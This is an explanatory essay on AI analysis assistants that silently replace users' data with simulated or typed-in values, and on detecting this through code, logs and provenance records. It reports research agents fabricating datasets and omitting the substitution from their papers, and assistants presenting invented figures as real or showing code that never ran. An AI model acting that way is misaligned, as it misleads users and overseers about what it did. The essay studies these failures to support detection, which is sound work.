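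In one run, Agent Laboratory created its own dataset instead of using the one supplied. Its log recorded that this was to make training or prototyping faster, but the finished paper did not mention the substitution. The paper reported an accuracy of 66 per cent, just under the ceiling of 70. In five runs, The AI Scientist v2 either used only part of the supplied data or made up new data, and the papers sometimes omitted this too. Four of those five runs reported accuracies above 97 per cent. A reader who knew the ceiling would have rejected these scores but would have had no reason to doubt the 66 per cent.

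NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reported that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected, but the only reason for fabrication that the paper quotes from the logs is speed. This matters a little for the design of chat tools, because an assistant could replace the user's data even when no error has occurred, and an interface that warned only about failed file reads would miss the replacement.

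### The code and the execution log

Users have found substitutions of this kind in their own work, and how they found them depended on what they could see. In *Anyone successfully using Code Interpreter via API for real analysis?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum for developers, someone describes asking GPT-4o for simple facts about staff, such as the highest and lowest salaries. Sometimes the program loaded the file, began the analysis, and then replaced the data with a hard-coded list of examples. This user could name the line that read the file and the list that replaced it, because he or she was working through the developer service and following the code. (A reply traced the trouble to how the user had attached the file.)

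In another thread, *Code Interpreter hallucinating?*, users relied mostly on the answers to spot problems. One uploaded a large public file and got a response about a different one. The user could not tell whether the model had made up the contents or opened somebody else's file, and worried about a security problem. Another asked about the same long file several times. The first answer described a list of people with ages and professions, the next described weather, and a later one described scores from a game. Repeating the question showed that the model was inventing data, as it might for the manager's random bars. A third user, with 28 days of Twitter data, found nothing wrong with the Python code but noticed that the model's text had part of the most popular tweet reworded and mentioned an account the user had never interacted with.

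These few complaints come from people who were annoyed enough to post, so they can't show how common the problem is. They do show that the code helps users find the cause, since the user who followed it could point to the step, while the users in the second thread knew only that something was wrong. Researchers have relied on the same kind of evidence. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) credits log analysis with revealing that automated research systems generate placeholder data after execution failures and report as if the analysis had worked.

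The code alone is not enough, however. In the salary case, the program contained a line that read the right file, and someone who found that line would have been reassured, but the numbers in the answer came from the list further down. The clinic manager's conversation could mislead a reader in the same way, because the code that failed contains `read_csv` and the code that drew the chart does not. To use the code as evidence, a reader has to trace the plotted value back to where it entered the program. The execution log helps because it shows the order of events, the error message between the two versions, and the printed results that the text should match. In Kucharski's career test, for instance, the identical keyword counts contradicted the answer that followed them.

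Even the log has gaps. Suppose the model had written the file-reading step like this:

```python
try:
    visits = pd.read_csv("waits.csv")
except FileNotFoundError:
    visits = example_visits()
```

The `try` line makes Python attempt the step below it, and the `except` lines run instead if the file is missing. Programmers often use this construction to keep a small problem from crashing a program. Here, `example_visits` is a function defined earlier in the program that fills a table with 1,800 random waits.

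If waits.csv is missing, Python runs the last line without showing an error message, because the program handles the error itself. Whether or not the file is present, the log has the same single entry, with the `read_csv` line, a return code of zero and a saved chart. Only the picture differs. A Python programmer could see from the code that the chart might be simulated, but could not tell from the log whether it was, unless the program printed something that differed between the two cases. The number of rows would not help, since it is 1,800 either way. Otherwise, the programmer would need a record of which files the program opened, and an ordinary execution log does not include one.

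The sign that data was simulated can also be earlier in the log than the reader thinks to check. Some of the agents that Guo and colleagues tested could not download a file, so they made one up and saved it under the expected name. The later code then reads that file as it would a real one. If the invented file has moved to another conversation, as with the clinic's waits_by_month.csv, the new log contains no sign that the data was invented.

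| Part of the answer | What can give simulated data away | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chart | Impossible values, totals that don't match, a conflict with what the reader knows, bars that change on a repeat request | The invented values are believable |
| Text | A note that the data are simulated, or a slip such as "the true value" | The model leaves it out, or the note gets separated from the numbers |
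| Code | A random generator or a typed-in list that feeds the chart | The program has a fallback, or reads a file that the model invented earlier |
| Execution log | A failed read followed by different code, or printed results that contradict the text | The program handles the error itself, or the invention happened in another conversation |

Premise 3 is therefore true as a comparison. The code and log are much better evidence than the chart and text, but they are not conclusive.

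Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help an automated reviewer detect breaches of good research practice. They gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, finished research projects and asked whether each contained a particular breach. They tested four breaches, each on 200 projects, half of which contained the breach. Given only the paper, the reviewer was right 51.4 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0 per cent of the time, catching 78.3 per cent of the breaches and wrongly flagging 30 per cent of the projects without the breach.

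The four breaches did not include invented data. The closest was data leakage, where a program trains on the data meant for testing, since both concern which data the code used. Accuracy rose most for leakage, from 45.5 to 80.0 per cent, but the researchers had planted examples of it by hand, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

The false alarms would be a serious problem in a chat tool. Suppose one chart in twenty contained simulated data, which is a guess, and the overall rates stayed the same. In 1,000 charts, the reviewer would catch 39 of the 50 simulated ones and flag 285 of the 950 real ones. Only about one warning in eight would be correct, and users would learn to ignore them. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model and a newer one would probably do better, but the proportion of false alarms would have to fall a long way before the warnings were useful.

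How a tool keeps its records may matter as much as who reads them. *Beyond Execution* (2026) notes that manual inspection is hard to scale when agents work for a long time. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system that stores provenance as it works. In its test, AI agents used each system's records to look for incorrect claims among 50 from that system and 50 from each of two others. The audits of the other two were less accurate, although one had left executed notebooks and transcripts and the other a fully readable folder of chronological logs, code, data and figures. The developers were testing their own system, so someone else should repeat the comparison.

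## Whether showing the code helps people who cannot program

ChatGPT could stop collapsing its code and print the program above every chart, as Open Interpreter does. That would make the code visible, which depends only on the interface. Legibility, meaning whether a given reader can understand the code, also depends on the reader. A Python programmer could read the clinic program in half a minute, but the manager would recognize little besides the names of her clinics.

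Showing the code can save a user from a bad decision only if she opens it, understands that her data is not in the chart, and acts on that, for instance by uploading the file again. Suppose 1,000 users each receive a chart of simulated data with the code folded away. If 100 of them open the code, half of those understand it, and nine in ten of those act, 45 users avoid the error. These numbers are guesses, used only to compare defaults. If the code were shown by default, the other 900 would see it too, but they are probably less curious about code and less able to read it than the 100 who opened it. The total would stay at 45 if none of them understood it, and rise to 315 if a third did and nine in ten of those acted. Most of the benefit of showing code by default therefore depends on how well people who would not have opened it can understand it.

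### Opening it

OpenAI and Anthropic could count how often users open the code under a chart, but none of the studies discussed here includes such a figure. The available evidence is about people in somewhat different situations.

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, showed 22 analysts at a large software company answers from OpenAI's Code Interpreter in a chat interface. The plain-language explanation was always visible, but the code was hidden until the analysts clicked a show/hide button. They used the code and its comments about as often as the explanation. But the researchers had asked them to look for mistakes, had taken them through a practice task that contained one, and were watching their screens. The clinic manager has a believable chart and no such instructions, so she is surely less likely to open the code.

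*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) is closer to everyday conditions, because it collected scientists' own accounts of using these tools. Running the code was the most common check, mentioned in 52.8 per cent of the accounts, followed by looking at the output, reading the code and looking at the charts. The checks varied little with programming experience. These scientists are only an analogy for the manager, since scientists who ask for code usually want the code and have no panel to open. Even so, the random version of the clinic program would pass the check of running the code, and probably the checks of looking at the output and the charts.

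Showing code by default saves users a click but doesn't ensure that they read the code. The business users in the next study had limited patience for technical detail, even when the researchers were paying them to look for faults.

### Understanding an accurate explanation

A plain-English account of what the code did should be much easier for a non-programmer to understand than the Python itself. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well business users can judge such accounts. They recruited people in marketing, sales or business development who had a degree, used marketing data at least monthly, and had no professional experience of programming or data science. These participants are close to the intended users of data analysis assistants, and 18 of 26 respondents said they used tools like ChatGPT to analyse data every day or every week.

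The participants received 27 weeks of sales and marketing data for a fictional TV company. They also received answers from a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to eight broad questions, such as why sales peaked on certain dates. The model wrote code until it ran without errors and then explained its methods and results. The participants saw only the explanations, all of which Virk and Liu had reviewed and, where necessary, edited to match the code and make sense to a lay reader.

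They also did a lot to make participants suspicious. Each task included a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the top three performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base payment.

Ten people took the first survey. Together they found many real flaws, and about 72 per cent of the flaws they identified involved technical content, so they could assess some of the statistics. But often only one person noticed a given flaw, the group did not find any flaw consistently, and nobody noticed some of the flaws that could have led to bad decisions. In one task, the model looked for the marketing plan that would maximise sales but kept each factor within the range the company had already tried. All ten people missed this flaw, although it takes no statistics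 to see that a company can spend more on advertising than it has before.

Virk and Liu then tried to make the explanations easier to judge. In a second survey, 18 new participants each saw four answers broken into separate steps and four with two alternative approaches added to each step. The clearest difference was on a question about how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The model had tested only one price, $1,000. Of the participants who saw the original paragraphs, 5 of 10 noticed this, compared with 8 of 9 who saw separate steps and 4 of 9 who saw steps with alternatives.

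The groups are so small that, if the format made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 8 of 9 and 5 of 10 would still turn up about one time in seven. This was also the only flaw for which separate steps made a substantial difference. The alternatives seemed to distract people on the pricing question, perhaps because they were technical while the flaw was simple, but on four other tasks the people who saw them found the most flaws. Those flaws had little to do with the alternatives, so Virk and Liu suggest that the extra material may have prompted more thought in general.

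Participants were better at noticing something wrong in the explanation than something missing from it, which matters a lot for simulated data. Most of them did not object when an analysis of sales peaks ignored holidays, which anyone in marketing knows about. No one named the variables that the model should have added when preparing the data. If the clinic assistant's text leaves out the substitution, the manager also has to notice an omission. She has less to go on than the participants did, because her explanation, unlike theirs, would be inaccurate.

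The study doesn't show that she would miss an explicit statement. "The file could not be opened, so these 36 values are invented" is much simpler than anything in the survey, and it resembles the one-price flaw, which most people caught when it had its own step. Invented data is harder to notice when the explanation omits that statement or puts it in a paragraph about axes and averages.

Some participants also said that charts and concrete figures, in place of statistical measures, would have convinced them. One answer judged a forecasting model by its mean squared error of about 133,936,095, which is hard to interpret without taking the square root to get a typical error of roughly 11,600. A chief marketing officer complained that there was no illustration to back up the result and that "we're just supposed to trust the results". The complaint about that answer is fair, but a reader who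 prefers charts and concrete figures may find the invented bars in the clinic manager's chart more persuasive than a page of real statistics.

### Analysts who had the data beside the code

Gu and colleagues report more hopeful results, with a different group of people and a richer interface. Their 22 participants all had some experience of data analysis. Nine were very comfortable with code, twelve were somewhat comfortable or neutral, and one had never written any. The interface showed the explanation and the code, along with a side panel containing the original data, the intermediate tables, and the result, all of which participants could sort and filter. Eight of the ten main tasks contained an error that Code Interpreter had actually made, such as counting units returned when the question was about products returned.

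The researchers recorded 52 checks. In 41 of them the analyst began with what the AI did, reading the explanation or the code. Analysts tended to turn to the data when something looked wrong. On 31 occasions an analyst had noticed an issue but had not yet decided whether it was an error, and on 17 of these they looked at the data next. One participant, for example, read that the assistant had picked the top-rated Nivea products and suspected that it had left out the brand "Nivea Men". Filtering the original table for that brand was a quick way to check.

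In 18 of the 52 checks, the researchers recorded no moment when the analyst noticed a problem. Only 13 checks were of correct answers, so analysts using this method missed at least five flawed ones. Reading the procedure sometimes misled them. One analyst worked out from the explanation and code what the result should look like, saw that it matched, and accepted a wrong answer. Another doubted a result at first but became more confident in it after comparing the explanation and code with the data.

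Several participants who did not know Python still got a lot out of the code. One, a strategist, worked out how to do the task in SQL, a database language, and compared those steps with the explanation and the code comments. Others looked for key words. But some became less confident in their whole check because they could not follow the code. One participant went back to the original data because they could not verify the steps that produced the intermediate tables.

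The clinic manager would probably do less well than these analysts. She knows no SQL that could help her read the code, and ChatGPT does not normally show the table from each step next to it. More importantly, most of the analysts started with the procedure and went to the data when they noticed something. If the text under her chart describes average waits by clinic and month, nothing in it prompts her to check the data. In the study's scenario, participants also knew that an intern had uploaded the right file, so they had no reason to ask whether the numbers were real.

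The hotel task suggests that it would help if the assistant stated its assumptions in plain language. The assistant had misread a column labelled "2021", but it wrote in its explanation that it was "assuming" the column held each hotel's rank in that year. Gu and colleagues observed that people often noticed errors faster when the assistant had spelled out its assumptions. The one participant who had never written code noticed a problem in this task, while looking mainly at the data. A single case proves little, but someone who cannot read Python can still understand a plain statement next to a table.

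### Replacing the code with steps or columns

If most users cannot read Python, a tool could translate it for them. Two groups at Microsoft Research and its university partners tried this in 2023 with Excel add-ins that never showed the code.

Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, turned each generated program back into short instructions such as "select column" and "count". They did this by analysing the program itself rather than relying on the model's account of what it had done. Twelve of the 24 participants used this version, and the other twelve used one that gave general advice on writing requests.

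In one task, participants used a table of Super Bowl games to find how many the city of New Orleans had won. The model often counted the three games played in New Orleans instead of the one won by the New Orleans Saints. A participant with little programming background said they saw at once from the steps that the program had used the "Host City" column, and knew to redirect it to "Winner". The participant could tell where the number came from because the steps named the source column in plain English.

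Everyone in both groups eventually finished every task, and the groups did not differ reliably in time or number of attempts. People who saw the steps recovered better from errors, in that they more often recognised a partly correct answer and built on it. The method covered only part of Python and failed to produce an explanation for 13 of 159 requests.

The other add-in, *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023), shows the steps of a calculation in the spreadsheet itself. For example, if a program creates initials from people's first, middle and last names, the user can expand the result into helper columns, one for each piece of the calculation, and see that the cells go blank for people without a middle name. A separate view groups rows that the program treats alike and shows one example from each group, so an odd group stands out even in a long table.

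Ferdowsi and colleagues asked 24 people to judge four generated columns, with at most seven minutes for each. Two columns were correct and two contained bugs that affected a few rows. Participants judged correctly in 43 of 48 attempts on the correct columns but only 20 of 48 on the faulty ones. The first figure is weak evidence of skill at checking, because someone who approved everything would have scored 48. In 16 of the 28 failures on the faulty columns, the participant ran out of time, and the researchers blame the time limit and the harder tasks. They found no significant improvement from the helper columns. On one faulty column, people who had them were less confident and did no better.

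In the interviews, participants were enthusiastic, and one called the helper columns a "show-your-work button". But 18 of the 24 were at least moderately experienced programmers, so the weak results on faulty code came from a group with more programming experience than the clinic manager. Helper columns also would not answer her question, because they show how a value follows from other columns in the table, and her invented waits do not follow from any column. The other view would not help either, because it singles out blank cells and the random waits have none.

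### Looking for a suspicious word

The manager does not need to understand the program to catch the problem in the version of the clinic program that draws from a bell curve. That code contains the word "random", and she only needs to notice it and ask what it is doing in a chart of last year's waiting times. It would be wrong to assume that she would overlook a plain English word.

But the word "random" has many legitimate uses in code. The sales-forecasting code that Virk and Liu print as an illustration contains it several times, although all the figures going into the model came from the dataset that the researchers supplied. "Random forest" is the name of a standard prediction method that combines many decision trees, and `random_state=42` makes the shuffling of the data repeatable. A program might also add a tiny random shift to each dot in a scatter plot so that dots with the same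 value do not hide one another.

The word "sample" is an even less reliable sign of invented data. In pandas, `visits.sample(5)` prints five random rows from the manager's own file, a sensible step before an analysis. A laboratory's spreadsheet may well have a column called "sample". Even when the word does mark invented data, as in the comment "create sample data", the manager could reasonably think it means a sample of her 1,800 visits.

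Typed-in data may contain neither word. The model could have written the waits like this:

```python
waits = {"A": [31, 28, 30, 33, 29, 27, 30, 32, 29, 31, 28, 30],
         "B": [29, 32, 31, 28, 30, 33, 27, 29, 31, 30, 32, 28],
         "C": [30, 29, 33, 31, 28, 30, 32, 27, 31, 29, 30, 33]}
table = pd.DataFrame(waits, index=range(1, 13))
```

Here `waits` is a set of three lists, each with one number per month. Nothing in it would look alarming to the manager, because it has the clinics' names and the word "waits", and its numbers match the bars. To see the problem, she would have to know that a program working from her file would calculate the averages, so they would not need to be written in the code.

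Liu and colleagues recorded a case in which a participant asked for each astronaut's average hours per mission, given a table with total hours in space and a list of missions. OpenAI's Codex typed out a list of 23 numbers, beginning 1653.5, 190, 167, 407, instead of writing code to calculate them. The researchers call this failure "raw data output". The first three numbers are right. The fourth should be 203.5, because Thomas Akers spent 814 hours in space over four missions. Checking the whole list against the table, and counting missions by the commas between them, gives 13 correct values and 10 wrong ones. Many of the wrong values equal the total hours divided by two, regardless of the number of missions. The line of code contains no word like "random", "sample" or "example", and the column has the right name.

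| What the code contains | Source of the plotted values | Result of searching for "random" or "sample" |
|---|---|---|
| `random_state=42` in a forecast | The user's file | False alarm |
| `visits.sample(5)` before the analysis | The user's file | False alarm |
| `np.random.normal(30, 5, size=(12, 3))` | A random generator | Correct warning |
| A typed-in list of 36 waits | The model | Missed |
| `read_csv("waits_by_month.csv")`, where an earlier chat invented the file | The model or a random generator | Missed |

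The manager would do better to look for the name of her own file. The genuine program contains `waits.csv` and the random one does not, so she could tell those two apart without knowing Python. The check would still mislead her in other cases. Code for a follow-up chart can reuse the loaded table without containing the file name, which would make her doubt a good chart. The program with a built-in fallback contains the file name whether or not it uses the file's data.

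Someone who does not know Python can read mainly the comments and names in a program, and the strategist in Gu and colleagues' study relied on these. But Python ignores comments, and a name has no effect on what a table contains. The model could write "load the clinic data" above a line that generates random numbers, and the program would run the same way. The manager could read that comment but not the lines that determine the plotted values.

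None of the studies discussed here tested whether people can spot simulated data. Virk and Liu's examples of flaws are mostly poor choices of method and missing factors. Gu and colleagues used errors in calculation and misreadings of the question or the data, and the bugs in the Ferdowsi study were faulty formulas. Liu and colleagues came closest, because some of their participants received typed-in values, but the code was hidden and the researchers did not measure whether anyone recognised the values as invented. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving non-programmers a file, a chart, and either the genuine or the random program, and asking whether the chart came from the file. Until someone does this, the case against relying on visible code is inferred from tasks that are harder or easier than the manager's, though the inference seems sound to me.

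### Acting on it

If the manager opens the code, sees `np.random.normal`, and realises what it means, acting on it is in principle the easiest part. She can upload waits.csv and ask for the chart again, then look for the name of her file in the new code.

The manager is more likely to have a vague doubt than to know what went wrong, and people do not always know how to act on a doubt. Before their main study, Liu and colleagues watched five spreadsheet users work with a version of the tool that did not explain its steps. When a result was wrong, participants rephrased the request about twice on average and then gave up. Asked what they would do next, they mentioned writing the formula themselves or searching Google. The manager could similarly average the waits by hand, which would work well if she has the time and the skill. Otherwise, she may decide that the chart is probably fine. She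 could ask the assistant whether the data is real, but the model would generate that reply too, so it would not be independent evidence.

A reader can also act on a misunderstanding. One of Virk and Liu's participants, a real estate manager, objected that the model should have used more of the data for testing than for training, the reverse of normal practice. An assistant that showed code to everyone would receive many objections like this. A user who rejected a good forecast because it mentioned a random forest would lose a useful answer, and after two or three such episodes she might stop looking at the code. Users may also rely on the AI too much, since earlier research cited by Virk and Liu found that explanations can increase reliance even when they are wrong.

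The strongest argument for making the code visible is that the manager can have it checked even if she does not understand it. She could send it to a colleague who does. She could also paste it into a second assistant and ask whether the chart uses waits.csv, which would probably work well for a program of ten lines. Both checks require an interface that lets her find and copy the code. Participants in the ColDeco study liked the idea of using its helper columns to explain their work to other people, so the wish for a shared check is real. However, only 2 per cent of scientists' accounts of how they check AI-written code mentioned a review by another person, and scientists are more likely than a clinic manager to have a programmer nearby.

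## Recording where each value came from

Anyone who checks the clinic program for the manager has to work from the code, which does not always show where the numbers came from, as with the program that has a built-in fallback. The software that ran the program handled every number in the chart, so it could have recorded where each one came from. Then nobody would need to read Python to find out.

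Database researchers have worked on this problem for more than twenty years and distinguish several kinds of provenance. The distinctions matter because some kinds are identical for the manager's two charts.

### Where, why and how

Take the bar for clinic C in March, and suppose that the 50 visits behind it average 47 minutes.

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two basic kinds of provenance for a value in a query result. Its where-provenance is the place in the source data from which the query extracted it. Its why-provenance is the source data that had some influence on its appearing in the result.

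*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) describes where-provenance as a link from an output cell to the source cells that the query copied, which must hold the same value. The letter C under the genuine bar has where-provenance because the program copied it from the clinic column. The bar's height, 47, has none because the program calculated it. The height of the random bar has none either, so where-provenance alone cannot distinguish the two charts. It would work better on a chart of single visits, in which each dot is one cell of the file.

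Why-provenance identifies the source rows that contributed to a result. Cheney and colleagues illustrate it with an online travel portal that has one table of agencies and another of tours. A query finds the agencies that offer boat trips. The agency BayTours appears in the answer because of its own row together with either of its two boat tours. Each pair is a "witness", meaning a set of source rows that is enough to put BayTours in the answer. For the March bar, the contributing rows are the 50 visits to clinic C that month. The random bar has no contributing rows, which is what the manager needs to know.

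Two results can have the same list of contributing rows but depend on those rows differently. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) gives an example in which two results both depend on rows r and s, but the query can calculate the first from s alone and the second from r alone. The paper records the difference as a formula for each result, 2s² + rs for the first and 2r² + rs for the second, and calls this how-provenance. A plus sign separates alternative ways of reaching the result, and a product marks rows that the query used together. So 2s² + rs means that there were three ways, two of which used row s twice. If row r turns out to be unreliable, setting r to zero leaves 2s² in the first formula and nothing in the second, so only the first result survives.

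Totals and averages need a further step. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) proved in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* that the scheme cannot be extended to totals without losing some of its useful properties, and they attached the formula to the calculated value itself. In their example, salaries of 20, 10 and 15 add up to 45, which the database stores as p₁⊗20 + p₂⊗10 + p₃⊗15. Each p stands for an employee's row, and ⊗ links the row to that employee's salary. Setting p₃ to zero gives 30, the total without the third employee.

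The March bar would need 50 such terms for the total and 50 for the count. If one of its waits, recorded as 240 minutes, was a typing error, the average could be corrected by dropping that row's terms, without rereading the file. It would change from 2,350/50, or 47 minutes, to 2,110/49, or about 43. Storing a separate answer for every set of rows that might remain could take 2⁵⁰ entries, about a million billion.

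*Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) extends the theory to queries that filter on a calculated value. The manager's query would do this if she asked for only the clinics with an average above 40 minutes. The rows for clinics A and B would then belong in the provenance too, because their values are the reason those clinics are missing from the chart.

### Entities, activities and agents

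These three notions assume a database that holds both the data and the query. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, applies to anything with a history, including files, paintings and cars. It describes that history with entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a chart. An activity, such as one run of a program, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or running software.

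For the genuine chart, a PROV record would have an entry for the run, which used waits.csv and generated waits.png. It would list the assistant's software as the agent, acting on behalf of the manager. A separate entry, called a derivation, would link waits.png to waits.csv.

W3C distinguishes use from derivation because a program can use something that doesn't affect the result. Its example is a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, the salary program that a developer described on OpenAI's forum loaded the right file but took its answer from a typed-in list. An accurate record of the files it used would have reassured the developer about a wrong answer.

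| Kind of record | Genuine bar | Random bar |
|---|---|---|
| Where-provenance | None for the height; the clinic column for the letter C | None for either |
| Why-provenance | 50 rows of waits.csv | No rows |
| How-provenance | 50 waits added up and divided by 50 | No formula over the file's rows; a fuller record would add one random draw with settings 30 and 5 |
| W3C PROV | The run used waits.csv, and the chart derives from it | The run generated the chart, with no link to waits.csv |

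PROV is a W3C format for recording that one thing derives from another. W3C does not specify how to establish the derivation, so a chat tool that adopted PROV would still need a way to do that.

### What the assistant writes and what the software stores

The easiest way for the manager to find out would be to type "did you use my data?" under the random chart. A good model may well answer correctly, because the conversation includes the error message and the second program. But the answer would be the model's account of its work, because the tool has not stored a list of which values reached the chart. In the version with the silent fallback, even a careful and honest model could only guess.

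*I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, from the data science website KDnuggets, gives some idea of how well models check an analysis. KDnuggets asked GPT-5.6 ordinary business questions about three small files. For the review, its testers pasted the first answer into a new session, attached the same file, and asked for every number to be verified for a presentation to executives.

The answer about a file of shipments had three faults. It reported 50 orders, 28 of them undelivered, but the file had 40 orders, 18 of them undelivered. It gave an average delivery time of 2.6 days, measured from dispatch, but the testers wanted the customer's whole wait, which averaged 6.09 days. It concluded that shipping was getting faster, but most of the newest orders had not arrived, so only the quick ones had a delivery time. The reviewing session ran code and corrected the order counts, but declared the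 other two claims correct.

The review of an answer about a file of Olympic athletes ran no code. The answer had compared the heights of medallists and other athletes using 126 of the 352 rows, because the other heights were blank. Neither the answer nor the review mentioned this. The review replaced an average height of 176.2 cm with 175.5 cm, a figure that no consistent grouping of the file produces, and used it to reverse the conclusion.

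This was a small, informal test of errors in analysis, and it did not include simulated data. The reviewing sessions also lacked the original log, so a model answering within the same conversation might do better. A newer model might too. Another run, in which KDnuggets found the problem by checking the session log, is more telling. The reply showed pandas code with sales figures underneath, as though the code had produced them, but according to the log, which the software had kept, no code had run.

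Software could also try to work out the origin of a chart later, without storing anything during the run. Cheney and colleagues call this the lazy approach and recording during the run the eager approach. Lazy methods don't slow the program down or require changes to it, but they need the program, the source data and the output. They would also give a misleading result for the program with the silent fallback. If a colleague uploaded waits.csv again and ran the program, it would find and read the file this time. Unless the colleague compared the bars in the two charts, they might conclude that the manager's chart had used her data, when it came from an earlier run in which the file was missing.

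Another lazy method is to search the file for the numbers in the answer. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tested this on papers by AI research agents in *Beyond fabrication*. When a paper reported a number for the wrong experiment, a check that the number appeared somewhere in the agent's files accepted it 87 to 95 per cent of the time. The manager's chart would pass just as easily, because a bar with a random value that rounds to 31 minutes would almost certainly match one of the 1,800 waits in her file.

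Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a better checker, which also tests whether the surrounding text identifies the right source. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and the annotators could trace most of the claims it did not certify. The checker would be useful for old reports without provenance records, but it is a poor substitute for recording provenance during the run.

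### Passing labels from the file to the bar

An eager record can be quite simple. The software gives each value a label when it enters the program and passes the labels on as the program calculates:

1. Each value gets a label for its source. A value from the upload gets "file", a value from a random generator gets "random", a number written in the code gets "typed", and a value downloaded from the internet gets "web".
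2. Each operation gives its result all the labels of its inputs.
3. When the program draws the chart, the software reads the labels on each plotted value.

The second step is almost exactly how Green and colleagues calculate why-provenance. In their version, each row starts with its own identifier, and the query merges the identifiers whenever it combines rows. The label method replaces the 1,800 row identifiers with four labels.

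Part of this already works in numpy. Zhao and Krishnan (2025), in *Fast Capture of Cell-Level Provenance in Numpy*, describe a prototype in which every cell of an array carries a list of the original cells it was computed from. When a program changes the sign of a number, the result keeps the list, and when it adds two numbers, the result gets both lists. *Compression and In-Situ Query Processing for Fine-Grained Array Lineage* (2024), an earlier paper on the same system, compares the method to taint tracking, which security engineers use to follow untrusted input through a program. A source label contains less detail than a list of original cells, so a program could pass labels along in the same way with less overhead.

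In the genuine clinic program, `read_csv` labels all 1,800 waits "file". Each average combines 50 of them, so it has only that label, and the software would report that 36 of 36 plotted values came from the file.

In the random program, the 30 and the 5 start with the label "typed". `np.random.normal` combines them with its own random numbers, so its 36 results are labeled "random" and "typed". Arranging the results in a table doesn't change their labels, and the count is 0 of 36.

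A chart can also be partly invented. Suppose the export from clinic C had left its waiting times blank. The `pivot_table` instruction would then produce a table with columns for A and B only, and the model might fill the gap with one more line:

```python
table["C"] = np.random.normal(30, 5, size=12)
```

The 24 averages for clinics A and B are labeled "file", and the 12 new values are labeled "random" and "typed", so 24 of the 36 values came from the file. It would be true to say that the chart used waits.csv, but the manager would learn nothing about clinic C from that. The execution log would not contain an error, because the file opened normally. *YouRA* (2026), a paper on research agents, uses similar categories to sort AI-run experiments into real, synthetic and fabricated, but it gives each paper a single category, which would not show her the gap either.

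If the program then added a bar for the average of all three clinics in each month, those twelve bars would be labeled "file", "random" and "typed". Of the 48 bars, 24 would come only from the file, 12 would be invented, and 12 would be a third invented. Counting every bar with "file" among its labels would give 36 of 48, which is too high, so the count should include only values with no invented input. But that rule would exclude a bar with one estimated wait among 50 just as it would a bar with 25. The software could distinguish the two by also storing how many inputs had each label.

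### Cases that the labels get wrong

Statisticians often measure the uncertainty of an average by drawing rows from a dataset at random, with repeats allowed, and averaging them again. In pandas, `visits.sample(frac=1, replace=True)` draws the rows. If the random choice of rows counts as an input, each resampled average is labeled both "file" and "random", although it uses only real waits. Where-provenance traces each resampled wait to the file alone, because the wait is a copy of a cell in waits.csv and the random number generator only chose which cell to copy. The label method therefore needs an exception for random numbers that select rows. The same exception covers a random train-test split, which sets some rows aside to test a forecast on data it has not learned from.

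Random draws based on the file's own averages are harder to judge. Suppose the model had calculated the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of clinic C's monthly averages, then set each of twelve new bars to *m* + *s* × *z*, where *z* is a random number from a standard bell curve. All 600 visits to clinic C contributed to *m* and *s*, so why-provenance would list 600 real rows behind every bar. The bars would be near 47, so the manager would be right that clinic C is slow, but any conclusion about its worst month would depend on the random numbers.

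How-provenance records the calculation, so it can distinguish these bars from resampled averages. In a resampled average, the random numbers determine how many times each real wait counts, whereas in *m* + *s* × *z* they contribute some of the minutes.

The formula still doesn't show whether the draws were wrong, because the same draws would suit a question about next year's waits. The record therefore has to include the manager's request. In PROV, the request can go in an activity's "plan", which W3C defines as the steps an agent intended to take towards a goal. The chat tool should store the manager's own message alongside any plan the model writes, because the model's plan is its interpretation of what she wanted.

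The request may not always make clear whether the user wants projected values. If waits.csv stopped in September and the manager asked for the year's waits by month, a program might chart real averages for nine months and project the last three. The labels would correctly show 27 values from the file and nine projections, but the assistant would still have to mark the projections on the chart or ask her whether she wanted them.

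Typed numbers are often harmless. A program that takes 20 per cent tax off a column of sales multiplies each figure by 0.8, so every result is labelled "file" and "typed". Treating all typed numbers as invented would flag this program, along with every conversion from minutes to hours. But a program that replaces blank waiting times with a typed 30 can also produce averages labelled "file" and "typed", and the manager would want to know about those. How-provenance distinguishes the two cases because it records that the tax rate scales real values, while the 30 replaces missing ones. The user may also have supplied the tax rate in the chat, and the tool would have to check her message to find out, because the code would not show it.

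Sometimes the model retypes real numbers from one program's output into the next program. Its first program might print the 36 genuine averages, and its second might contain them as a typed list to draw the chart. The labels would show 0 of 36 from the file, although every bar was right. The warning would still be reasonable, because the model can make mistakes when it copies numbers and the software doesn't guarantee that it copied these correctly. A tool could compare the typed list with the earlier printout, position by position, which is a much stricter test than looking for a number anywhere in a file. It could also instruct the model to reuse the stored table instead of retyping it.

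The labels also fail when invented data goes through a file. If the model saves 36 random waits as waits_by_month.csv and a later program reads that file, a simple version of step 1 would label them "file". None of the database notions helps if each program has its own record, because the second program did copy its values from a file. A chain of PROV entries across both runs resolves this by showing that the first run generated the file. The software should use the label "file" only for uploads, and values in files that the code wrote should keep their original labels.

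The chain of provenance records breaks if a colleague downloads waits_by_month.csv and uploads it to a new conversation. The service could store a checksum (a short code calculated from a file's exact contents) for every file it offers for download, and look for a match when someone uploads a file. The match would fail if the colleague changed even one cell. Including the provenance record in the file would be better, but CSV files have no standard place for one.

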